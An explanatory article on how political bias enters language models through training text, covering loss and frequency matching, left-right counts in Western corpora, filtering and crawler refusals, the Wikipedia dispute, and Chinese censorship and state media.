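# Political bias in the training text of language models, and whether a model can be politically neutral

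## How does a language model pick up political views from text?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. It learns to make these estimates from a training corpus, a collection of text that can contain trillions of words. People wrote that text under particular governments and for particular readers, and other people deleted parts of it or chose which parts to use. Political bias in a language model is a tendency of its answers to favour one ideology, party or government over others. Research has concentrated on left-right politics in Western democracies and on how models treat governments that control their country's press, above all China's. In both cases, a model can acquire a slant that nobody intended, because predicting text well involves reproducing the proportions in which opinions occur in it.

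### From web pages to an assistant

Most training corpora begin with a web crawl, an automated copy of public web pages. The largest open one comes from the nonprofit Common Crawl, which regularly publishes new archives. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes an archive of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered in two weeks. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new. The rest had appeared in earlier crawls, so a page that stays online for years can enter the archives many times. If a censor removes a page within a day, it may never be archived.

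Developers then filter the raw crawl. For its open model Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI started with 104 Common Crawl archives from 2013 to 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team dropped pages with blocklisted words in their addresses, pages that a classifier did not recognise as English, and pages with fewer than five sentences. None of these rules is political, but the language filter discards almost everything written in Chinese, Russian or Arabic.

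Pretraining comes next and takes most of the computing power. The model practises predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of a word) across the whole corpus. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, sets out the full sequence. The team released the data and code for a family of six models, and trained the largest on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Its data include roughly 10 trillion tokens of text generated by programs (synthetic text), so a corpus can also contain whatever slant those programs had.

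This stage produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since web pages do both. Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, which continues the same kind of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text (1.9 trillion tokens for the largest K2 model). They usually count it as the last part of making the base model.

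Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the model to imitate example answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the model's attempts and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The data for this stage are often orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining corpus, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025).

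How much outsiders can learn about this process depends on what the developer releases. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, distinguishes proprietary models, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the few fully open models, which also come with their training data. Researchers can train an open-weight model on more text and see how its answers change, but they need the original corpus to count the political documents it learned from.

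### Why prediction reproduces proportions

During pretraining the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty called the loss:

loss = average over all tokens of −log p(next token | preceding text)

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, the penalty is zero. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6 (with natural logarithms).

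Take a context that occurs many times in the corpus. A share q of its occurrences continue with approval of some policy and the rest with criticism, and the model gives approval the probability p. The average penalty is then

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of the average loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only where p equals q. If q is 0.9, a model that also gives "approval" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.325. The average loss rises to 0.693 if the model gives it 0.5, and to 0.470 if it gives it 0.99. The same holds for any number of possible continuations. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) write the loss as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. This divergence measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets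 are equal. A model therefore has the lowest loss when its probabilities equal the frequencies in its corpus.

In an invented example, a corpus holds 1,000 Chinese and 1,000 English passages that mention a certain policy, and 900 of the Chinese passages and 300 of the English ones approve of it. A model that ignored the language could do no better than predict approval with 60% probability everywhere, for an average loss of 0.673. A model that uses the language of the preceding text can predict approval with 90% probability after Chinese and 30% after English, which lowers the average loss to 0.468, and training pushes towards that solution. The fitted model has no single view of the policy, since 90% of its Chinese answers and 30% of its English ones express approval.

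Now someone alters the Chinese passages and leaves the English ones alone:

| Change to the Chinese text | Approving | Critical | Approval in Chinese | Approval in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90% | 30% |
| Delete 80 critical passages | 900 | 20 | 97.8% | 30% |
| Put five copies of each approving passage online | 4,500 | 100 | 97.8% | 30% |
| Delete every critical passage | 900 | 0 | 100% | 30% |

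Deleting four fifths of the criticism changes the ratio of praise to criticism exactly as much as publishing the praise five times. But copying the praise leaves all 100 critical passages in the corpus, so a model asked for objections can still draw on them, whereas deleting all the criticism leaves it nothing in Chinese to draw on. Governments can do both at once. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, describe state coordination as flooding the training data and censorship as removing potentially critical content from it. Developers can undo part of the flooding by removing duplicates, though this works better on exact copies than on reworded versions of the same message.

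The way a system chooses words can widen the gap further. If the model in the example always chose the most probable continuation, it would always approve in Chinese and never in English. Including three copies of each approving English passage would then reverse the English answer, because 900 approving passages would outnumber the 700 that do not approve.

Real models match their corpora less exactly. They rarely meet the same long context twice, so they generalise from similar ones, and text in one language has some effect on answers in another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours true statements over equally common false ones. The study used small models and mathematical problems, each of which appeared in the corpus with both a correct and a wrong solution. Where the errors were random, the correct solution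 held 59% of the probability in a model of 86 million parameters, a modest advantage. Where the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the advantage disappeared in all but one set-up. When consistent errors made up 60% of the text, the models ranked the wrong solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% of the text this rose to 90%. Mathematical problems are very different from political questions, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models. But an official line that thousands of outlets repeat in the same terms resembles the consistent rule far more than random error.

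Post-training weakens the link between how often a view appears in the training text and how often the model expresses it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models are often well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things turn out to be so, while post-trained models may not be. Xie and colleagues attribute the change to the objective of reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of whatever earns reward, however rare it was in the data. Repeated updates can push the probability of a slightly favoured answer towards certainty. If the people scoring answers slightly preferred criticism of the policy, the model in the example could end up criticising it nearly every time, in Chinese as well.

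### What bias looks like in an answer

The most obvious kind of political view a model can pick up is open support for or opposition to a policy or claim. Waight and colleagues gave the open-weight model Llama 2 additional training on news scripted by the Chinese state. Its answer to whether China is an autocracy then changed from yes to no, and the new answer called China a democratic country.

A text can favour one side through its wording or omissions without making any claim that a reader could dispute. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and did not mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites.

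Other answers were false. One described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. A single error like this proves little, since the non-Chinese models also got between 6% and 10% of the answers completely wrong. Errors suggest political influence when they cluster on subjects that a government restricts. Refusals also have to be compared with responses to less sensitive questions, because a model may refuse out of general caution rather than because of the subject.

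OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sorts political bias into five categories. Three are political opinions that the model presents as its own, one-sided coverage, and refusal without a valid reason. The other two are language that dismisses the user's political view and language that amplifies it. The list does not include falsehood, which is central for Pan and Xu. Amplification makes it harder to say which way a model leans, because a model that echoes every user would sound left-wing to some and right-wing to others, and its average would be near the middle.

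### Two scales, and who does the rating

Studies of Western politics mostly place answers between left and right. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) score a model on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare and environmental protection. Scores run from −1 for consistent opposition to +1 for consistent support. They acknowledge that the left-right axis simplifies a wider range of ideologies, and their method discards centrist texts along with apolitical ones. Studies of state influence instead measure how favourable an answer is to a government. Waight and colleagues had raters choose which of two answers to the same question, one from a Chinese prompt and one from an English prompt, was more favourable to the Chinese government. If raters chose the answer from the Chinese prompt 50% of the time, there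 was no difference between the languages.

A finding on the government scale does not carry over to the left-right scale, or vice versa. Answers that flatter the governments of Vietnam, ruled by a communist party, and Türkiye, ruled by a conservative one, sit at the same end of the government scale but at opposite ends of the left-right scale. Critics of the Chinese government include both free-market liberals and Marxists. So we can't predict how a model will treat Beijing from whether its corpus has more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and a model that praises Beijing in Chinese need not favour higher welfare spending in English. The numbers also differ in kind. The pairwise score is relative, so it can be high even when both answers are critical, as long as one is less critical than the other.

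Researchers often use a model judge, a language model that rates or compares other models' answers, when there are thousands of answers to rate. OpenAI used one of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, to score answers for bias from 0 to 1. Even the reference answers that the company had written to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. A judge is also trained on web text and may share the slant it is supposed to detect, so researchers need to check its ratings against human ones. Ceron and colleagues did this for the models they used to label documents. On news articles, the models identified 75% of the right-leaning pieces but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so their count of left-leaning documents is probably too low. Human labels are also imperfect. Two annotators who marked the stance of the same documents agreed closely on environmental protection (0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance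 and 1 is full agreement) but much less on financial policy (0.48).

### Where the slant can enter

Political views first enter a language model through the supply of text, which depends on what people write, what a state orders newspapers to print, and what stays online long enough for a crawler to copy. Developers train on the resulting mix of views even if they never think about politics.

Developers then make their own selection, deciding which languages to keep, which sites to exclude and how much of each kind of text to use, usually for reasons of quality. The K2 Team chose its mix by predicted benchmark scores, and that choice also determined the political proportions of the text.

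The third point is later training, when developers can deliberately add or suppress political behaviour to act on their own convictions, satisfy their customers or comply with the law.

A developer's home country can matter at each of these points. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* lists the choice of training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules it has to follow as possible influences, and warns that their effects are hard to separate in closed models. If a Chinese model says nothing about a protest, censors may have deleted accounts of it before the training text was collected, or the developer may have trained the model to avoid the subject. To help separate these causes, Pan and Xu ask the same question in English and in Chinese. If gaps in Chinese text were the whole cause, the model should do much better in English, where the accounts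 survive, whereas a rule imposed by the developer could block the answer in both languages.

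## What political text do Western web corpora contain?

Developers of English-language models use similar sources of text: a general web crawl, Wikipedia, news sites, forums and books. The crawl is the largest source, and most of it has nothing to do with politics. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) sorted the world's million most visited websites by subject. Shopping sites were the largest group, at 18.6%, and a sample of Common Crawl's text had a broadly similar mix of subjects.

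A few countries host most of this text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, an English corpus that Google researchers had filtered from a single Common Crawl archive, and estimated that servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of its pages. For every 1,000 pages hosted in the United States, India hosted 34, and Pakistan and Nigeria each hosted fewer than one, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to where an author lives, since many sites rent servers abroad. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also describes how an active minority of users produces most web content, and how people from rich, educated, Western societies are overrepresented in that minority.

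News is more prominent in the collections that developers regard as high quality. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, counted the sites in OpenWebText, an open imitation of the corpus behind OpenAI's GPT-2. OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. The BBC and the Guardian each supplied 1.5% of the documents, followed by the Washington Post, the New York Times and Reuters. 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents. Books probably add less open political argument. In Books3, a large collection of copyrighted e-books, the most common authors were American and British writers, especially of romance, mystery and children's books.

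### Counting left- and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues estimated how much of this text takes a political side. They drew uniform random samples from the training data of three open models. They aimed for 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, and 200,000 from most of the other corpora. They excluded the code and mathematics portions and any non-English text.

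Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document as left, right or neutral. Ceron and colleagues prompted them to consider partisan vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), agreement with party positions, and which aspects of an issue the text emphasised or omitted. The prompt used left and right in the American sense, equating left with Democratic or progressive views and right with Republican or conservative ones. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers kept the other model's political label. If the models chose opposite sides, the researchers used Gemma's label. They chose these rules to catch as many political documents as possible, accepting more false labels as a result.

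| Dataset | Stage of training | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Mid-training | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
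| Olmo 3 preference pairs | Post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The classifier labelled between 94% and 98% of the documents in each dataset as neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training sets have the highest ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents but the smallest shares of political text, and the ratio of 6.28 is based on only 523 right-leaning documents. Some common topics in those sets centre on words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respectful", so the classifier may have counted an assistant's routine advice against stereotyping as left-leaning.

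The ratio also depends on how a developer mixes its sources. For Olmo 2, the same developer's previous version, the ratio is 2.75 in the pretraining corpus and 3.12 in the mid-training corpus, both well above the ratios for Olmo 3. The mid-training text was more carefully selected, but its ratio was higher than the pretraining corpus's in Olmo 2 and lower in Olmo 3, so stricter selection had no consistent political effect.

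Left- and right-leaning documents share many subjects, including the federal government, climate policy and relations with China. Left-leaning documents more often discuss the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities, gender equality, renewable energy and affordable housing. Right-leaning documents give more space to markets, taxation, net neutrality, Christianity, gun laws and the legal side of abortion. These differences did not appear in RefinedWeb, where the 20 most frequent topics were the same for both groups.

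### How accurate are the counts?

A classifier can miss political documents or label non-political ones as political. Ceron and colleagues tested theirs on 2,923 news articles labelled by human annotators, and it missed 41% of left-leaning articles and 25% of right-leaning ones. If it missed documents in Dolma 3 at the same rates and made no other mistakes, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 2.25 instead of 1.77.

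False labels are harder to correct for. In a test where 39% of the articles were neutral, 83% of those the classifier marked as left really were left. About 94% of the documents in Dolma 3 are neutral, which creates far more opportunities for false labels. The published precision and recall figures imply that the classifier marked between 4% and 12% of the neutral news articles as left. At those rates, the roughly 445,000 neutral documents in the Dolma 3 sample would produce between 17,000 and 54,000 false "left" labels, but the classifier assigned only 18,196 "left" labels in total.

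The classifier's error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages than on news. In the news test, it gave 14% of neutral articles a political label. At that rate it would have produced 62,000 false labels in Dolma 3, more than twice the number of political labels it assigned. The likely reason is that a neutral report on a tax vote is easier to mistake for partisan writing than a programming tutorial is. When Ceron and colleagues grouped 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest clusters were casual conversation, Python code and arithmetic. Only 658 documents fell into the cluster on government and elections.

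But even a low error rate would change the result. If the classifier wrongly marked 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as left and another 1% as right, removing these would raise the ratio from 1.77 to about 2.4, because equal numbers of errors on both sides hide part of a real difference. If it instead marked 1.8% of neutral documents as left and none as right, these errors would account for the whole difference between the sides. The classifier did better in a second test, on web documents, where it found 81% of the left-leaning and 89% of the right-leaning ones. But that test included no neutral documents, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier labels a neutral page as political.

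The team also counted documents from the 94 most visited American news outlets of 2019, classing each outlet as left- or right-leaning according to which label annotators had given more of its articles. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the matching documents in Dolma 3 and 85.9% of those in RefinedWeb. This check covered only documents that the classifier had already marked as left or right, although the team describes it as free of the classifier. A large left-leaning share was also likely because 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) counted as left-leaning. The human labels are more informative, since annotators marked 1,148 of 4,434 articles from these outlets as left-leaning and 627 as right-leaning, a ratio of 1.83. This supports the view that popular American news sites, which corpora copy heavily, publish more left-leaning than right-leaning articles.

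A better check is to look at policies one at a time. A different model, GPT-5.4 mini, classified each document as supporting or opposing a position on each of eight policy issues, with instructions to answer "neutral" unless the text clearly took a side. In the Pile, 2,697 documents supported civil rights and minority protections and 887 opposed them. For environmental protection, 1,061 were in favour and 313 against. The split on restricting migration was much closer, with 459 in favour and 533 against. The balance leaned left on all eight issues, though only weakly on law and order. The four corpora used before post-training had very similar profiles, with an average correlation of 0.96.

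In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of neutral documents by using keywords to search five corpora for text about 32 US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For a case on lethal injection, the search found 206 documents in Dolma, an earlier version of the same corpus. Llama 3 70B then rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly for it). Its ratings agreed fairly well with human ones on a sample of 80 documents (rank correlation 0.68). The resulting profiles matched the answers of most of the models tested. This method doesn't measure how much political text a corpus holds, and its results depend on the keywords, although leaving out a fifth of the documents at random made no significant difference.

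All these checks rely at some point on a model to classify text as left or right. *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics* (Chun, Choi and Kwon, 2025) found that models trained to detect political bias in news had learned to recognise the outlet, and could rely on that instead of the argument. Ceron and colleagues used general-purpose models without such training, but these may recognise outlets too. In an earlier test, *LLMs Left, right, and center* (2024), GPT-4 rated news sites from their web addresses alone, and its ratings were slightly further left than those of Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates outlets by hand. The human labels and the policy-by-policy counts agree with the classifier, so these corpora probably contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text. The size of the difference is much less certain than the narrow margins of error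 around each ratio suggest (1.73 to 1.82 for Dolma 3), because those margins account only for sampling error.

### What filters remove

Before training, developers remove text that they consider offensive or badly written from the crawled data. The crudest method is a list of forbidden words. C4's developers dropped every document that contained any word from a public list of mostly sexual and obscene terms. According to figures from Dodge and colleagues, this removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The discarded documents were more than three times as long as those kept, presumably because a longer text has more chances to include a listed word.

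Dodge and colleagues also found that the list removed a disproportionate share of text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. A classifier found 447,032 documents in this variety in C4 before the word list was applied and 280,604 after. The list removed 37% of them, compared with 8% of all documents. But annotators who speak the variety found its features in fewer than half of the texts they checked, and some were lists of search terms and names of rappers.

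Quality filters replace the word list with a statistical model of good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web pages, and preferred pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, so such filtering may increase the share of political text in a corpus. The scores did not correlate with the factual reliability of news sources.

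Word lists and quality filters may well push the left-right balance in opposite directions. Black and LGBTQ Americans vote mostly for Democrats, which suggests that word lists remove more left-leaning than right-leaning text. Quality filters favour writing from cities and highly educated areas, which also vote mostly for Democrats. None of the filter studies measured party politics, so the net effect is unknown. The changing ratios in the Olmo corpora suggest that the effect varies by recipe.

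More recent pipelines still make some of these decisions without analyzing the page's text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score based on words in the web address. *FLUX* (2026) rejects every page from a blocklisted domain before analyzing its content. Blocking by domain removes every page of a miscategorized site, however harmless the pages are.

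Other developers use a language model to judge the quality of text. To build FineWeb-Edu, researchers had a model grade half a million web extracts for educational value, then trained a smaller system to apply similar grades to hundreds of millions more. Deas and colleagues report that only 0.0009% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu contained African American Language, the lowest share in any corpus they examined. The highest was 0.18%, in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2. Most of the 16 filters they tested were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language.

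The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the old word lists cause much of the damage from filtering. The audit applied two word lists and two trained classifiers to sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl archive. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, C4's word list accounted for 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs showed a small difference in the other direction. Two annotators who reviewed a sample would have kept 88.5% of the flagged content.

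None of these four filters targets political opinion. For comparison, the team ran Qwen3Guard, a safety model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Of the sentences it labelled unsafe or controversial, it classified 22.8% as politically sensitive. Western filters can still change the political mix of a corpus, but in these examples they do so as a side effect of rules about obscenity, hatred or style.

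### Which publishers refuse AI crawlers

Publishers can keep their text out of new corpora. Most do so with robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the crawlers it doesn't want. Compliance is voluntary, though tests in 2025 found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the files of 3,668 news outlets and compared them with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check:

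| Type of outlet | Share that refuses OpenAI's training crawler |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

The refusals mainly remove text from the centre, and they remove more from the left than from the right. If a corpus would otherwise contain two left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, removing articles at these rates would lower the ratio to about 1.7. A broader measure also shows the most refusals in the middle, but no such difference between the two sides. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the audiences of 15,200 websites by the share of registered Democrats and Republicans among the Twitter users who had linked to each site. The crawler was refused by 7.3% of sites with a strongly Democratic audience, 7.0% of those with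 a strongly Republican audience, and 18.5% of those with a mixed audience.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Some sites also refuse to send pages to crawlers that identify themselves, regardless of their robots.txt rules. The gap was smaller here, with 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites blocking Anthropic's crawlers this way.

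It is less clear whether these refusals have already changed corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb, an English corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and found that strongly partisan sites supplied 27.7% of its tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. In the same paper, they report growth since 2023 of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, which is hard to reconcile with such a modest rise. They do not claim that refusals caused the rise. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that now refuse Common Crawl's crawler, but developers can still use those copies. Corpora therefore mainly lose text about recent events, for which no earlier copy exists.

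The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other popular AI crawlers. Licensing deals explain such exceptions, so two companies that crawl the same web can collect different newspapers. Paywalls have a similar effect even where robots.txt permits crawling, because a crawler without a subscription copies only what the publisher shows to everyone. Many sites also forbid copying in their terms of service. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an audit which found that such terms covered 45% of C4, while robots.txt restrictions alone covered 5%.

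### Forums and their moderators

Forums contribute text and influence which other pages developers collect. OpenWebText followed links that Reddit users had upvoted, so its selection reflected their tastes. In 2016, 43% of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative, and 71% were men, according to figures cited by Gururangan and colleagues.

Moderators then delete posts, and Reddit sometimes closes whole communities. In June 2020 it banned r/The_Donald, a large forum for Donald Trump supporters, and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse on the same day. A crawler that arrives after a ban can't copy the community's posts. Text from banned communities can also help developers filter out similar text from other sites. HateBERT, one of the classifiers that Stranisci and colleagues audited, was trained on posts from communities Reddit had banned for abuse. How these bans and filters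 change the left-right balance is unknown.

### The dispute over Wikipedia

Wikipedia influences training text beyond its own pages because developers use it as a standard of good writing, as OpenAI did in GPT-3's filter. Anyone can edit it, but relatively few people write most of the content. Gururangan and colleagues point out that editors are less likely to come from rural areas and that an Anglo-American perspective dominates the English edition.

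Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks editors to represent all significant views in proportion to their place in reliable published sources. The editors decide which sources are reliable. In 2017, editors of the English edition ruled out the Daily Mail, a right-leaning British newspaper, as a source for most purposes. OpenWebText, released in 2019, contains 58,000 documents from the newspaper's website. The training text of a model that uses both collections therefore includes the newspaper's own articles, even though Wikipedia draws on little of its reporting.

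Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who became one of its best-known critics, argues that these decisions shut out conservative outlets and make the site repeat the liberal press's views. Defenders answer that the ratings depend on an outlet's record of accuracy, and that the policy never guaranteed political parties equal space. The evidence partly supports each side. Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, measured political slant in the language of 28,000 articles on American politics. The early articles leaned Democratic on average, but the slant shrank over the following decade, mostly because newer articles leaned the other way. Rozado (2024), in *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, found a mild to moderate tendency to mention right-of-centre public figures in more negative terms than left-of-centre ones. The pattern did not hold for British members of parliament or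 American think tanks.

Neither result settles the argument, because the two sides use different standards. Critics compare Wikipedia with the range of public opinion, while its policy refers to the range of opinion in reliable sources. Negative wording about a politician may also reflect either an editor's dislike or a criminal conviction, and counting words doesn't distinguish the two.

Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia is not the main source of the imbalance. RefinedWeb's makers left Wikipedia out because they expected developers to add it separately. Yet RefinedWeb's ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 2.27, which is higher than Dolma 3's. Copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites may have slipped through, but they are unlikely to account for most of the left-leaning documents.

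Some critics have tried to replace Wikipedia instead of reforming it. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, which Musk promoted as a less biased alternative. *What Did Elon Change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared the two soon after the launch and found that much of Grokipedia's content closely followed Wikipedia's, though articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more than the rest. Grokipedia also cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable, including the conspiracy site Infowars. People who think the editors' ratings are partisan may see this as restoring excluded voices, but it also brings in sites with a record of publishing falsehoods. Grok was trained on web text, and a developer who trained on Grokipedia instead of Wikipedia would be replacing the judgement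 of volunteer editors with the output of another company's model.

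## How do censorship and state media shape Chinese web text?

Western filters change the political content of a corpus largely by accident, but the Chinese government changes it on purpose, through censorship and state-coordinated media (news that a government scripts or selects, whoever publishes it). Censorship removes text and also discourages people from writing it. Researchers can count the copies of an official article, but they can only infer what censorship has kept out of the corpus.

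### What censorship removes

Nobody outside the Chinese platforms knows how much text they delete. China Digital Times' *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026), a monthly tally by a nonprofit that archives censored writing, lists 39 articles that disappeared in November 2026. Their subjects included a criminal sentence for someone who had demanded unpaid wages and the suicide of an associate professor at Yan'an University. The whole archive holds 2,785 articles, only a small fraction of what disappears, as the anoni.net community points out in *Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September 2026* (2026). The archive is a better guide to which subjects are censored than to how much is deleted. Those subjects include local grievances as well as the famous taboos of Chinese politics.

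Censors also target posts for their negative mood. China Media Project, a research group that follows the Chinese press, describes a two-month campaign from September 2025 against "malicious incitement of negative emotions" on all major platforms, which covered pessimistic content and even excessive self-deprecation. According to *Exposing State Repression*, a study of protesters' blogs, the government under Xi Jinping wants less "negative energy" online, such as posts about state abuse, and more "positive energy". Such a campaign can remove complaints that never mention politics, so the remaining text may be more positive about life in China than the people who wrote on those platforms were.

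Many writers leave things out to avoid trouble. Archivists can sometimes recover a deleted article, but they can't recover something that was never written. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "sanitized content" for what remains after deletion, alteration and self-censorship. A crawler that visits Chinese sites copies only this sanitized content.

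### The blocked encyclopedia and its replacement

When a government blocks a foreign site, the text stays online but the site loses readers and contributors. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, describe how this happened to the Chinese edition of Wikipedia. China blocked it on and off after its launch in 2001, and has blocked it completely since 19 May 2015. By one estimate they cite, the 2015 block reduced the site's traffic by about 3 million page views a day. An earlier block, in 2005, led to fewer contributions even from people outside mainland China, who could still edit but had lost much of their audience.

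Instead, mainland readers mostly use Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the search company Baidu. By 2019 it had 16 million entries, 16 times as many as Chinese Wikipedia. Its editors must register under their real names, and their changes go through review before they appear. On national leaders, political subjects and the military, editors may cite only government outlets such as the news agency Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. The site had no entry for the "June 4th Incident" (the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests) or for the activist Chen Guangcheng. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the site automatically returned an error.

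Developers like large corpora, and some had already begun to train Chinese language software on Baidu Baike. To see what difference this makes, Yang and Roberts compared word embeddings trained on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. Word embeddings are an older technique than language models. They represent each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers scored a word such as "democracy" by how much closer it lay to a set of positive words than to a set of negative ones:

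score = average cosine with the positive words − average cosine with the negative words

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. For each concept, Yang and Roberts subtracted Wikipedia's average score from Baidu Baike's and divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a result of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. They used two pairs of word lists. The first contrasts stability and prosperity with chaos and decline, as party propaganda does when it compares China with Western democracies. The second comes from a general dictionary of positive and negative words.

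| Concept | Stability against chaos | General positive against negative |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| The Chinese Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

A negative number means that Baidu Baike associates the concept with less favorable words than Wikipedia does. The differences for freedom and collective action on the general list are small enough to be due to chance, but most of the others match the party's preferences. Yang and Roberts found differences of similar size when they compared Wikipedia with the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper.

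The results for dissidents are contradictory. Baidu Baike associates them with chaos, yet on the general list its associations for them are more favourable than Wikipedia's. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about dissidents to give their names stable associations. Two thirds of 18 denounced people had more pages linking to them on Chinese Wikipedia than on Baidu Baike, even though Chinese Wikipedia is much smaller. By contrast, heavy promotion gave the party consistently favourable associations.

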